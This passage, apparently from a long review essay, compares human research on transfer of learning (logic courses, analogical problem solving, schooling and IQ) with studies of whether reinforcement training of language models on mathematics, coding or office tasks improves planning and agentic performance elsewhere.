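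The more mathematics courses students had taken, the more their conditional reasoning tended to improve. The correlation was 0.31 across all students and 0.66 among natural scientists. Squaring these correlations shows that mathematics courses were associated with about 10% and 44% of the variation in improvement. This is some of the best evidence that mathematics teaches logic, but it is only a correlation, and students choose their courses. Humanities students also improved, so mathematics can't be the whole explanation. The test was also limited. Attridge and Inglis point out that it had only four conditional problems, all versions of a card puzzle whose meaning psychologists dispute.

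### Cards, receipts and a course in logic

The puzzle is the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people pick the A, often with the 4. The correct answer is the A and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The 4 doesn't need to be turned over, since the rule allows a consonant with an even number.

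A course in formal logic covers exactly this type of reasoning. In *Pragmatic versus Syntactic Approaches to Training Deductive Reasoning* (1986), Cheng, Holyoak and colleagues tested students before and after a one-semester course with about 40 hours of teaching. The students' errors on four selection problems fell by only 3%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

People do much better when the same puzzle is about permission or obligation. Asked to check that every receipt for more than $20 has a signature on the back, few have trouble seeing that they should look at the large receipts and the unsigned ones. The setting doesn't have to be familiar. In an earlier experiment by Cheng and Holyoak, about 60% of people solved a version that said only that anyone taking "action A" must first satisfy "precondition P", compared with 20% for the original cards. Cheng and colleagues later found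 that a brief lesson on how obligations work improved performance on the selection task, especially on problems that people could read as obligations.

Nisbett thinks statistics is easier to teach than logic because it refines rough ideas people already have. Most people know that one bad meal doesn't prove a restaurant is bad, and a lesson on sample size makes that idea more precise. In his view, much of formal logic has no everyday counterpart. This explanation fits the results, but Nisbett's group developed it after seeing many of them. It would be more convincing if someone used it to predict correctly which new rules will transfer.

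Other studies also suggest that the case against logic lessons is weaker than it looks. *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching* (Stenning, 1995) reported significant transfer from undergraduate logic courses to a range of verbal reasoning problems. Some psychologists argue that people solve the selection task by picking the cards that seem relevant, without reasoning from the rule. If they are right, Cheng and colleagues may have missed a real benefit of the logic course. But the gains among law students and natural scientists would then be doubtful too, because they were measured with the same kind of task.

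### Having a method and thinking of it

Even people who know a useful rule may not realise that it applies to a problem. Fong and colleagues asked students why a businesswoman who has an excellent first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed when she goes back. Only 5% of students with no statistics course gave a statistical answer. Another version posed the same statistical problem but made the role of chance obvious, because the diner was a man in Japan who couldn't read the menu and chose by dropping a pencil on it. Half of the untrained students mentioned chance when answering this version.

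The pencil had no effect on the quality of the statistical answers, so it seems to have helped people think of a rule but not apply it better. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, had already identified several things that prompt statistical thinking, including a clear role for chance and a culture that treats the subject statistically.

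In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak measured the gap between knowing a method and thinking to use it. They used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker in which a patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The doctor can destroy only the tumour by aiming several weak rays from different directions so that they meet there.

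Before seeing the puzzle, some participants read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all of them are mined so that a large force would set off the explosives while a small group could pass safely. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they all arrive together. These are the approximate results across Gick and Holyoak's experiments:

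| What participants had | Share who found the converging rays |
|---|---|
| The puzzle alone | 10% |
| The fortress story, with no hint | 30% |
| The fortress story and a hint to use it | 75% |

The hint was only that a story they had read might help, so participants still had to work out how. Without the story, 10% found the answer. The story alone raised this by 20 percentage points, and the story with the hint raised it by 65. By this rough measure, fewer than a third of the people who could use the story did so unprompted, although they had read it only minutes earlier.

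In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak looked for ways to make the hint unnecessary. Adding a statement of the general principle to a single story didn't help. People did much better when they read two different stories with the same solution and described what the stories had in common. The better someone's description captured the shared idea, the more likely they were to solve the tumour puzzle. Stating the principle also helped when people had two stories instead of one.

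The chess players who solved only the easier version of Race to 100 may have had a similar difficulty.

### What a year of school adds

Schools teach hundreds of methods in many settings over many years. If learning transfers because it is varied, schooling should have broader effects than any single course.

Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets, with more than 600,000 people in total. Clever children tend to stay in education longer, so a simple comparison of graduates and early leavers would be worthless. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob accepted only three designs that deal with this problem:

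| Who is compared | Gain per extra year, in IQ points |
|---|---|
| People with the same earlier test score who then had different amounts of education | 1.2 |
| People educated before and after a change in the law on compulsory schooling | 2.1 |
| Children of nearly the same age whose birthdays put them in different school years | 5.2 |

IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15, so these gains range from 0.08 to 0.35 standard deviations for one year.

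The first design depends on how well the early test captures the differences between people. Two children with the same score at 11 may differ in ambition or health, and either could affect both their education and their later score. The second design avoids most of this problem because nobody chooses to be born just before or after a reform. Researchers divide the change in average scores by the change in average schooling. If a reform adds half a year of schooling on average and scores rise by one point, the estimate is two points per year. But the estimate applies mainly to people who would otherwise have left school early, and it assumes that nothing else changed at the same time.

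The third design gives the largest estimated effect, probably in part because researchers usually test the children while they are still at school. Some of what a seven-year-old gains from an extra year may fade, or the other children may catch up, so the lower figures from the other two designs are a better guide to what lasts. Researchers using the first design have found benefits in people tested in old age.

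None of this settles whether school raises general intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a general factor, *g*. If schooling raised *g*, scores should rise on every kind of test, with the largest gains on the tests that reflect *g* most strongly. If it taught specific skills, the gains would be on tests of the skills in the curriculum.

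Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, examined 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at age 11 and a set of tests at about 70. The model that fitted best linked education directly to certain tests, with no effect on general intelligence (*g*). Carlsson, Dahl and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills*, used the almost random timing of the tests that young Swedish men took for military service. Extra days at school raised the men's scores on vocabulary and technical knowledge but not on logic or spatial puzzles.

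The larger meta-analysis found benefits across broad categories of mental ability. Because schools teach a broad range of skills, this could reflect either a general effect or specific gains in many areas. The two studies designed to separate these explanations both favour specific skills. Gaining many specific skills would still help a person cope with many situations, but it gives no reason to expect improvement at tasks that no lesson resembles.

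### Conditions for transfer

The clearest successes in this research come from teaching a rule that applies across subjects. Sample size, for example, matters when judging both meals and baseball, and Judd also argued that a learner who understands a principle can apply it to a new case. But abstraction alone isn't enough. The logic course was also highly abstract, and it barely helped students with Wason's card task.

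Examples help people recognize a general principle beneath the details. In the gumball experiment, worked examples added to the benefit of the abstract explanation. Gick and Holyoak's second set of experiments suggests that learners should compare examples that differ from each other. People who read only a single story about a fortress may remember the fortress rather than the principle.

Learners must also recognise when the rule applies, and ordinary courses often seem to neglect this. Economists teach that money already spent should not affect a decision, because no choice will bring it back. Someone with tickets to a game should stay at home if the star player is out, it has started to snow, and they would have stayed at home had the tickets been free. Nisbett reports that students who had taken one economics course followed such rules no more often than students who had taken none,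 but that sessions of less than an hour on these rules made students more likely to use them. The effect was still there two weeks later, when the researchers telephoned the students under the pretext of an opinion poll.

This is the closest Nisbett's group came to teaching strategy, since anyone carrying out a long plan has to know when to abandon it. But the short sessions taught a single rule, and an opinion poll measures only what people say they would choose. For language models, the corresponding question is whether training on mathematics changes which strategies they select, not just how well they carry them out.

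Broad improvement seems to take much longer. Economics professors used the cost-benefit rules more often than biology or humanities professors, both in personal choices, such as whether to walk out of a bad film, and in policy questions. Years of practice in different settings may have made the rules a habit, but people who already think this way may also be more likely to become economists. The schooling research handles this selection problem better, and in it a whole year of varied lessons adds only a few points.

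## Language models trained by reinforcement on mathematics alone

To see whether training on mathematics changes how a language model handles other kinds of problems, researchers can train it on mathematics alone and then test it on those problems. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Huan and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B base model on about 47,000 mathematics problems.

One copy of the model was trained by reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each problem, and the other by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a larger model's correct solutions. Both then took 12 tests in three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (programming, science, medicine and planning), and "non-reasoning" tasks such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage. Huan and colleagues concluded that gains in mathematics from reinforcement learning transfer to other fields, while SFT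 often makes a model lose general skills.

They measured this with a Transferability Index, calculated separately for each of the two groups outside mathematics:

relative gain on a test = (score after training − score before) ÷ score before

Transferability Index = 100 × average relative gain in the group ÷ average relative gain in mathematics

An index of 100 means the model improved by the same proportion on that group of tasks as it did in mathematics. A negative index means it improved at mathematics but got worse at the other tasks.

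### Reinforcement against imitation

Huan and colleagues also surveyed more than 20 publicly available reasoning models, and most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains. They list the index for 15 models. For non-reasoning tasks, it is negative for all nine SFT models and positive for five of the six trained by reinforcement.

The contrast is much weaker for other kinds of reasoning, which matter more for planning. Eight of the nine SFT models have a positive index there, and among the largest models the method makes no visible difference:

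| Model (32 billion parameters) | Training | Index, other reasoning | Index, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker2 | SFT | 16.0 | −24.5 |
| S1.1 | SFT | 13.4 | −36.8 |
| LIMO | SFT | 16.8 | −6.7 |
| DAPO-Qwen | Reinforcement | 15.8 | −6.8 |

These models differ in their training data and starting points, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the training method. In the version of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a model learns from its own text. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, which is called *on-policy* training, whereas in ordinary SFT it trains on solutions from another source. On-policy training transferred better whether the training signal came from rewards or from supervised learning.

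A model that learns from its own text, as in reinforcement learning, changes less than one trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Huan and colleagues had two copies of a base model, one trained each way, write a resignation email and counted the points at which each departed from the base model's preferred wording. The reinforcement copy departed at 14 points and the SFT copy at 158. The SFT copy's additions included "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in solving a hard algebra problem but not in a resignation email.

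Differences in forgetting complicate the comparison between the two methods. A model that has forgotten less will do better on most tests than one that has forgotten more, even if neither has learned anything useful for them. Researchers can show that training on mathematics improved another ability only if the trained model beats its own base model, and that result depends heavily on how well they measured the base model.

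### The planning score

The only planning test among the 12 was ACPBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about planning problems, such as which actions are possible in a given situation. The reinforcement copy's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. At face value, this sixfold increase suggests that training on mathematics alone made the model much better at planning.

The ACPBench result accounts for most of the index for other reasoning. The score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%, and the index averages this gain with the results of only three other tests. When the index is recalculated from the published scores without ACPBench, it falls from roughly 80 to roughly 15.

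The starting score of 10.7% is also hard to believe, because random guessing among nine or fewer options would do better. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the reinforcement training with the same base model and nearly the same problems, and measured ACPBench scores of 54.3% before training and 66.1% after. The two teams' trained models score within a point of each other, but their scores for the same untrained model differ by almost 44 points.

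The teams tested the model differently. Both used multiple-choice questions and took the model's single most probable response. Cheng and colleagues put the questions in the model's own chat format and allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens. Huan and colleagues used a general-purpose testing program. A base model has mainly learned to continue text, so it may reason correctly about a question and never state which option it chooses, or go on to invent another question. A marking program that looks for a letter in a certain place will count this as wrong. In simplified form:

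measured score = share of answers in a usable form × accuracy of those answers

Suppose a base model would choose correctly 54% of the time but gives a usable answer to only one question in five. Its measured score is 0.2 × 54% = 10.8%. If training teaches it to state its choice every time and raises its accuracy to 66%, its score rises by 55 points, although it is only 12 points better at choosing correctly. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how both teams' results could be accurate and still give very different impressions of transfer.

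A 12-point improvement on planning questions after training only on mathematics would still be notable. This is a relative gain of 22%, and using that figure instead of 511% gives an index of about 15. But when Cheng and colleagues trained a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the same problems, its planning score fell.

| Score (%) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
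| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

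After training on mathematics, Qwen improved at planning and got worse at using tools, while Gemma did the reverse. If mathematics trained a general ability to plan and act, both skills should have improved together. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, the gap between the two skills widened, with planning at 72.1% and tool use at 20.6%.

The comparison between Qwen and Gemma is not entirely fair. The Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so it had less to gain from practice at giving usable answers. It also scored only two or three points higher on the AIME problems after training, so there was little improvement to transfer.

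Format may still affect some of these scores. It seems unlikely that training on mathematics made Qwen more than four times better at understanding a passage. CoQA scores depend on how closely an answer's words match a short reference answer, so a model can raise its score by learning to be brief. Format can also exaggerate forgetting. After SFT on mathematics, both models scored 0.0% at telling true statements from invented ones. Guessing should be right about half the time, so lost knowledge alone would not explain that score. On the science test, Qwen scored 56.1% after SFT and 47.3% after reinforcement.

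More training doesn't make the results outside mathematics easier to predict. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 steps and then continued training to step 350. The mathematics scores stayed close to the curves, but the planning and programming scores were more erratic.

### Practising conversation instead

Comparing a model with its own base version has the same weakness as comparing chess pupils with children who had no extra lessons. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran something close to an active control by training copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised competition mathematics, and its answers were checked automatically. Another practised open-ended conversation, and its replies were scored by a separate model that had been trained on people's preferences and saw no correct answers.

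| Score (%) | Base model | After mathematics | After conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

The programming score rose from 58.5% to 82.9% after training on mathematics, but the copy that practised conversation gained almost exactly as much. By this comparison, the mathematics itself contributed less than one of the 24 points, so the rise is not evidence of strong transfer. Training on mathematics had a clearer advantage on the AIME problems, the hardest mathematics in the comparison.

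Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong model of people's preferences may give higher scores to correct and well-reasoned replies, so the second copy may have practised reasoning during its conversation training. The training was also short, and longer training on mathematics might produce a larger gap.

Yin and colleagues also found that format explains little of the improvement on MATH500. After mathematics training, the share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, while the share with correct reasoning but the wrong format fell only from 1.8% to 0.6%. They prompted the model to put its final answer in a box, and the base model nearly always did. Format errors are therefore a serious problem on some tests and negligible on others, and a base score below chance is a good warning sign of them.

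### Law, medicine and finance

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested whether reinforcement learning helps with questions that have no standard sequence of steps. They compared 18 publicly available models with the earlier versions they were trained from, using 16 tests of mathematics, programming, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields a model was trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

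Outside their training fields, the models' results varied widely around the average, from a loss of 27.9 points to a gain of 24.3. The format problem probably contributed here too, since one of the starting models scored 0.5% on a set of simple programming tasks and its trained version scored 76.8%. But the medians show much the same pattern as the averages, with a gain of about 1.7 points inside the training fields and a loss of about 2.5 outside them.

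Because developers had trained these models in many different ways, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy in mathematics, one in programming and one in knowledge-based subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 points across everything else. It improved at programming, so the loss came from the knowledge-based questions, mostly from one financial test, where its score fell from 52.0% to 44.7%. Its score on legal questions hardly changed.

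None of the three copies improved significantly outside its own field. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a different small model, from Meta's Llama family, accuracy outside mathematics rose by a small but statistically significant 1.41 points. The first model had already learned from the worked solutions of DeepSeek-R1, the model that developed a habit of reconsidering its own steps. If such habits account for the transfer, the first model had probably gained most of the benefit before the experiment began.

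Hu and colleagues think that gains transfer between fields with similar patterns of reasoning. To measure similarity, they had one AI model solve 1,470 problems and another label each step as planning, calculating, checking and so on. They compared the mix of steps between fields on a scale where zero means identical. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-based subjects, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge-based subjects.

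This explanation is close to Thorndike's view that training on one task helps with another to the extent that the two overlap, and it fits the transfer from mathematics to programming. But it can't explain why training on knowledge-based subjects significantly improved mathematics scores while training on mathematics lowered scores in the knowledge-based subjects, since the measured similarity is the same in both directions.

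None of the 16 tests involves planning or an opponent. The legal and financial questions are still relevant to strategy because they require a model to weigh incomplete or conflicting information, as a negotiator must. There was no sign that training on mathematics improved this ability.

### Choosing among strategies

Cheng and colleagues have an explanation for why the same mathematics problems can improve planning in one model and harm it in another. They treat each answer as two decisions, in which the model first picks a strategy and then carries it out:

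chance of success = sum over the suitable strategies of (chance of picking the strategy × chance of carrying it out correctly)

On this account, much of what training changes is the first factor. To look for such changes, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after its mathematics training, and had a language model sort the answers by approach. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, Qwen used three approaches before the training, but afterward it used one of them, a form of binary search, in all 16 answers.

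Their mathematical theory assumes that the model has a fixed library of strategies. Every training problem strengthens the strategies that work on it, and this carries over to a new problem to the extent that the model represents the two problems in similar ways internally. For a new problem, each strategy therefore has a total:

support for a strategy = sum of the new problem's overlaps with the training problems on which that strategy works

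In the limiting case that Cheng and colleagues analyse, only the strategies with the highest support remain, in the same proportions relative to each other as in the base model.

Suppose that a model facing a negotiation works backwards from the desired outcome with probability 0.5, splits the problem into cases with probability 0.3, and asks the other side what it wants with probability 0.2. Mathematics supports the first two strategies equally and gives no support to the third, because an equation can't answer questions. After training, the probability of working backwards is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625. If the model carries out every strategy perfectly, its chances of success change as follows:

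| What the negotiation requires | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|
| Working backwards | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Splitting into cases | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Asking the other side | 0.2 | 0 |
| Either working backwards or asking | 0.7 | 0.625 |

The model has learned nothing new about negotiation. It does better where the strategies reinforced by training on mathematics work, and fails completely where they don't. In practice, training would stop before the limit, so the model would still ask questions, but rarely.

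The theory also explains why supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can cause more forgetting than reinforcement does. Reinforcement strengthens every strategy that produces right answers, whereas SFT strengthens only those in the demonstrations. If all the demonstrations split problems into cases, the trained model would always do the same, and its chance of solving problems that require working backwards would fall from 0.5 to 0.

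This account fits the mixed results well, but it would also fit many other results. To predict whether training on mathematics will help with a particular task, researchers would have to know which strategies the task needs, how often the base model uses them, and how closely the model's representation of the task overlaps with its representations of the training problems. These are hard to measure in a real model. Because the account assumes a fixed library of strategies, it can show that reweighting them is enough to produce gains elsewhere, but not that training never creates a new one.

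### New strategies or rare ones

Some of Qwen's answers do look new. After training, 12.7% of its answers used an approach absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

But 16 answers are too few to show that the base model would never use an approach. If the model uses an approach in 5% of its answers, there is about a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) that none of the 16 will include it. This is why researchers turn to Pass@N, although Yue and colleagues and Yang drew different conclusions from it.

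Cheng and colleagues took this up to 1,024 attempts per problem and again got mixed results. These are the scores for Qwen before and after mathematics training:

| Test | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@1024, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

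The two AIME results point in opposite directions, but each year's competition has only 30 problems, and each difference amounts to just two of them. Yin and colleagues combined three years of AIME problems and found that their mathematics-trained model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 32. Because 32 is far fewer than 1,024, this result doesn't rule out a reversal with more attempts.

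BoxNet is the most relevant of these tests because it is a planning puzzle, in which the solver directs agents on a grid to move coloured boxes to matching targets. Qwen improved both on a single attempt and over many. After its mathematics training, Gemma solved 30% of the puzzles within 1,024 attempts, up from 16%, but its success rate on a single attempt fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

Even the rise on BoxNet does not prove that Qwen learned a new way to plan, because training may have made a strategy it already used more common. Suppose the base model solves a puzzle once in a thousand attempts. Its chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is about 64%. If training makes the successful strategy ten times as common, that chance rises above 99.9%. Across many such puzzles, Pass@1024 would rise sharply without any new strategy. Similarly, if training makes a rare strategy even rarer, Pass@1024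 can fall while Pass@1 improves.

### Dropping a method when problems get harder

Reweighting makes it important to know whether a model will keep using a good strategy when the problems change. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, tested this with artificial puzzles that make it easy to see how the model is working. Each puzzle gives the model an output and a short program that turns one string of digits into another. The model has to find several inputs for which the program would produce that output.

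One of these programs adds the first and last digits, divides the sum by 5 and puts the remainder in first place. It replaces each middle digit with its remainder after division by 5 and drops the last digit. If the output is 42, a solver can pick 1 as the last digit of the input and work out that the first digit could be 3, since 3 + 1 = 4, and the middle digit could be 2, so 321 is a solution. Pang and Wang call this *derivation*. The alternative is *enumeration*, guessing complete strings and checking each one. Enumeration is practical with three digits, which allow 1,000 possible inputs, but impractical with ten, which allow 10 billion.

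Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50,000 of these puzzles, mainly rewarding correct answers. On new puzzles of the same difficulty, it answered about 91% correctly and used derivation in 85% of its responses. They then made the puzzles harder by asking for more solutions, lengthening the outputs, doing both, or using programs that change the length of the string.

When the only change was a request for more solutions, accuracy stayed above 80%. On the other three sets of puzzles, where guessing was least likely to work, the model used derivation, the effective method it had learned, less than half the time. It fell back on enumeration instead, often until it reached its response length limit. Its accuracy on the programs that change the string's length was only 6%.

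Giving the model easier practice puzzles largely solved this. Pang and Wang trained another copy with half of its puzzles drawn from programs where each output has exactly one input, such as reversing the digits and adding 1 to each. This copy did no better on the original type of puzzle. But on the programs that change the string's length, it used derivation 91% of the time, versus 48% for the first copy, and was much more accurate. Pang and Wang argue that when only one input is correct, guessing almost never earns a reward, so training favours derivation more strongly.

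The two copies also seem to have chosen their methods at different points. Pang and Wang could use the first copy's internal state to predict its method, with better than chance accuracy, before it had written any reasoning. They could do this for the copy with mixed training only after it had analysed the program. The first copy may therefore have chosen a method without analysing whether the puzzle called for it.

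This result comes from a single model, which Pang and Wang selected because it could learn the puzzles but had not already mastered them. A Llama model reached only 27.1% accuracy after training on the same type of puzzle, and a newer Qwen model reached 97.8% after just 20 steps. Stronger models may drop good methods less often, or only on much harder problems.

The mixed training also helped slightly on real mathematics. Average accuracy over six mathematics tests was 35.1% for the original model, 35.9% for the first copy and 39.8% for the copy with mixed training. Some of these tests are very small, and on AIME 2025 the original model solved one problem while the copy with mixed training solved three.

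Choosing the right method more often did not always produce more correct answers. When Pang and Wang raised the share of single-solution puzzles from half to three quarters, the model used derivation even more often, but its accuracy was lower than with the even mixture. It made arithmetic mistakes and had less practice at finding several different solutions.

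## From coding and puzzle training to long multi-step tasks

In most of the tests so far, a model reads a question and writes one answer. Someone running a business has to act, see what happens and act again, perhaps hundreds of times. Researchers call a task that a model does this way an *agentic task*, and a model that answers single questions well may still be bad at such tasks.

*Portable Reasoning*, an article from Amazon's AI laboratory, describes a model that solved mathematics problems well as plain text but did much worse when the same problems appeared on a web page and it had to click on a box and type the answer. It tended to describe what it would click next without working out the problem. The Delhi schoolchildren had a similar difficulty when they were given familiar sums in a pretend market.

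Amazon then used reinforcement learning to train the model on a few thousand of these web-page problems. The gap shrank, and the model also got better at web-page questions about other subjects, such as history and law. Amazon gives no scores for this, and the new questions used the same kind of web page. The model may mainly have learned to keep reasoning while it operates a page, which is useful but isn't the same as planning.

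### Training on 1,700 coding tasks

The strongest evidence that coding practice helps with longer work comes from Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a large coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of them, the model had to make a specified change to an existing program. In the other 700, it had to produce something by typing commands in a command-line environment.

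The model never saw the tests that graded the requested work. For changes to existing programs, a further set of tests checked that everything else still worked:

reward = share of the requested checks that pass × (1 if every test of existing behaviour passes, otherwise 0)

A model that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks and breaks nothing gets a reward of 0.25. A model that satisfies all 12 but breaks one thing that used to work gets 0, so it can't make up for damage by adding more features. Partial credit also lets the model learn from tasks it never completes, which an all-or-nothing reward would not.

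After one pass through the tasks, the model did better on all six outside tests that the researchers tried:

| Test | What it asks for | Solved before | Solved after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing problems in existing software | 439 of 731 | 474 of 731 | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | Adding features to existing software | 30 of 113 | 49 of 113 | 0.008 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 60 of 89 | 73 of 89 | 0.028 |
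| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder and longer command-line tasks | 1 of 74 | 8 of 66 | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0 of 66 | 5 of 66 | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | Building complete systems over several hours | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.089 |

SWE-Marathon is the most interesting of these for long-term planning. Experts estimate that some of its tasks would take a person up to 400 hours, and nothing in the training was on that scale. But the rise from one solved task to five could be luck. There is much stronger evidence for the overall improvement, since the pooled result across the independent sets of tasks has a p-value below 0.001. The DeepSWE gain is smaller when measured from the same model's published score, equivalent to 35 solved tasks, instead of from the researchers' own run.

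These p-values account for chance variation in the tasks but not in the training, which the researchers did only once. They also didn't give a copy of the model the same amount of training on other tasks for comparison. All six tests involve computer work, mostly programming, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the model became better or worse at anything else. The three researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks like these and so has an interest in showing that they have broad benefits.

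### Almost finished

The original model's failures help explain where the gains came from. It usually left out part of a job it was able to do. In the researchers' own DeepSWE run, it failed 83 tasks, but the median failure still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and in 84% of the failures the model had broken nothing.

One task listed 20 requirements for an addition to a web program. The original model built nearly all of it but didn't put two functions where the instructions specified, so 16 of the 137 tests failed. The trained model put them in the right place and passed all the tests.

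Small improvements in reliability can have a large effect on tasks like this. If a model meets each of 20 requirements 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the task 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. At 98% reliability per requirement, it will complete the task 67% of the time, without learning to do anything new.

Mehta and colleagues found three other recurring problems in the original model's work when they compared it with the trained model's work on the same tasks. The original model sometimes tested only the cases its program had been built to handle, and it sometimes broke things it had been told to preserve. When it had no reference solution, it could build a test on the same mistaken assumption as the program. In one physics task, it treated a two-dimensional problem as one-dimensional, wrote a one-dimensional solver and checked it against one-dimensional data. The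 trained model picked a two-dimensional solution, worked out what input would produce it, and used the pair as an independent check, which exposed an error.

The researchers conclude that what carried over was "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge of programming. The examples fit this well, but they come from tasks the original model failed and the trained model passed, so the trained model will look more careful in them. To know how much of the improvement came from these habits, we would also need to know how often the trained model showed them when it failed, and whether it sometimes lost them on tasks the original model had solved.

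*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that reinforcement learning in about 120,000 coding environments also improved a model's mathematics, general reasoning and use of other tools. Without a copy of the model trained for as long on something else, it is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from coding.

### Office work that improved coding

If the habits are general, training on some other kind of long task should improve coding. Surge AI tested this too, in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), by training a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score rose from 20.5% to 26.3%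 on SWE-Bench Pro and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, an earlier version of the command-line tests.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) examined changes in the model's behaviour in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. On SWE-Bench Pro, the model ran a formal test of its program in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. It also reread less material and added about 112 lines of code per task instead of 416.

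The original model made some of the same mistakes in both kinds of work. In an office task, it had to plan a timetable using only second-year courses. It correctly ruled out a first-year statistics course, added that course later while fixing an overcrowded semester, and then said that every course met the rule. In a programming task, it correctly preserved certain characters in a file, then removed them to satisfy an outdated test. In both cases, the model broke a requirement it had already understood while fixing a local problem. The trained model avoided both mistakes. Surge AI compares it to a junior engineer who gets better at reviewing code after a year of planning weddings.

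The improvement on SWE-Bench Pro is probably not due to chance. The model newly solved 77 of the 731 tasks, but the overall scores imply a net gain of only about 42, so it must have failed about 35 that it had previously solved. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if training had made no difference. But Ritchie and colleagues studied only the newly solved tasks. Examining the 35 or so newly failed tasks could show whether the new habits have drawbacks, such as making edits that are too small.

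What in the training caused the improvement is less clear. Before the reinforcement stage, the model learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, at the office tasks, and it could have picked up that model's working habits. The reinforcement stage also gave some reward for activity, so an attempt that met fewer than half of the criteria could still get up to 0.40 for using tools several times, using more than three different tools and finishing normally. The researchers did not test the imitation or the activity reward separately, and they did not train another copy on the same amount of coding.

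Performance got worse when the researchers continued the reinforcement learning for a second and third pass through the 363 tasks.

### Losses in unfamiliar environments

Both of Surge AI's experiments used large models and hundreds of varied tasks. Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, in one environment at a time and found that this could worsen its performance in other environments.

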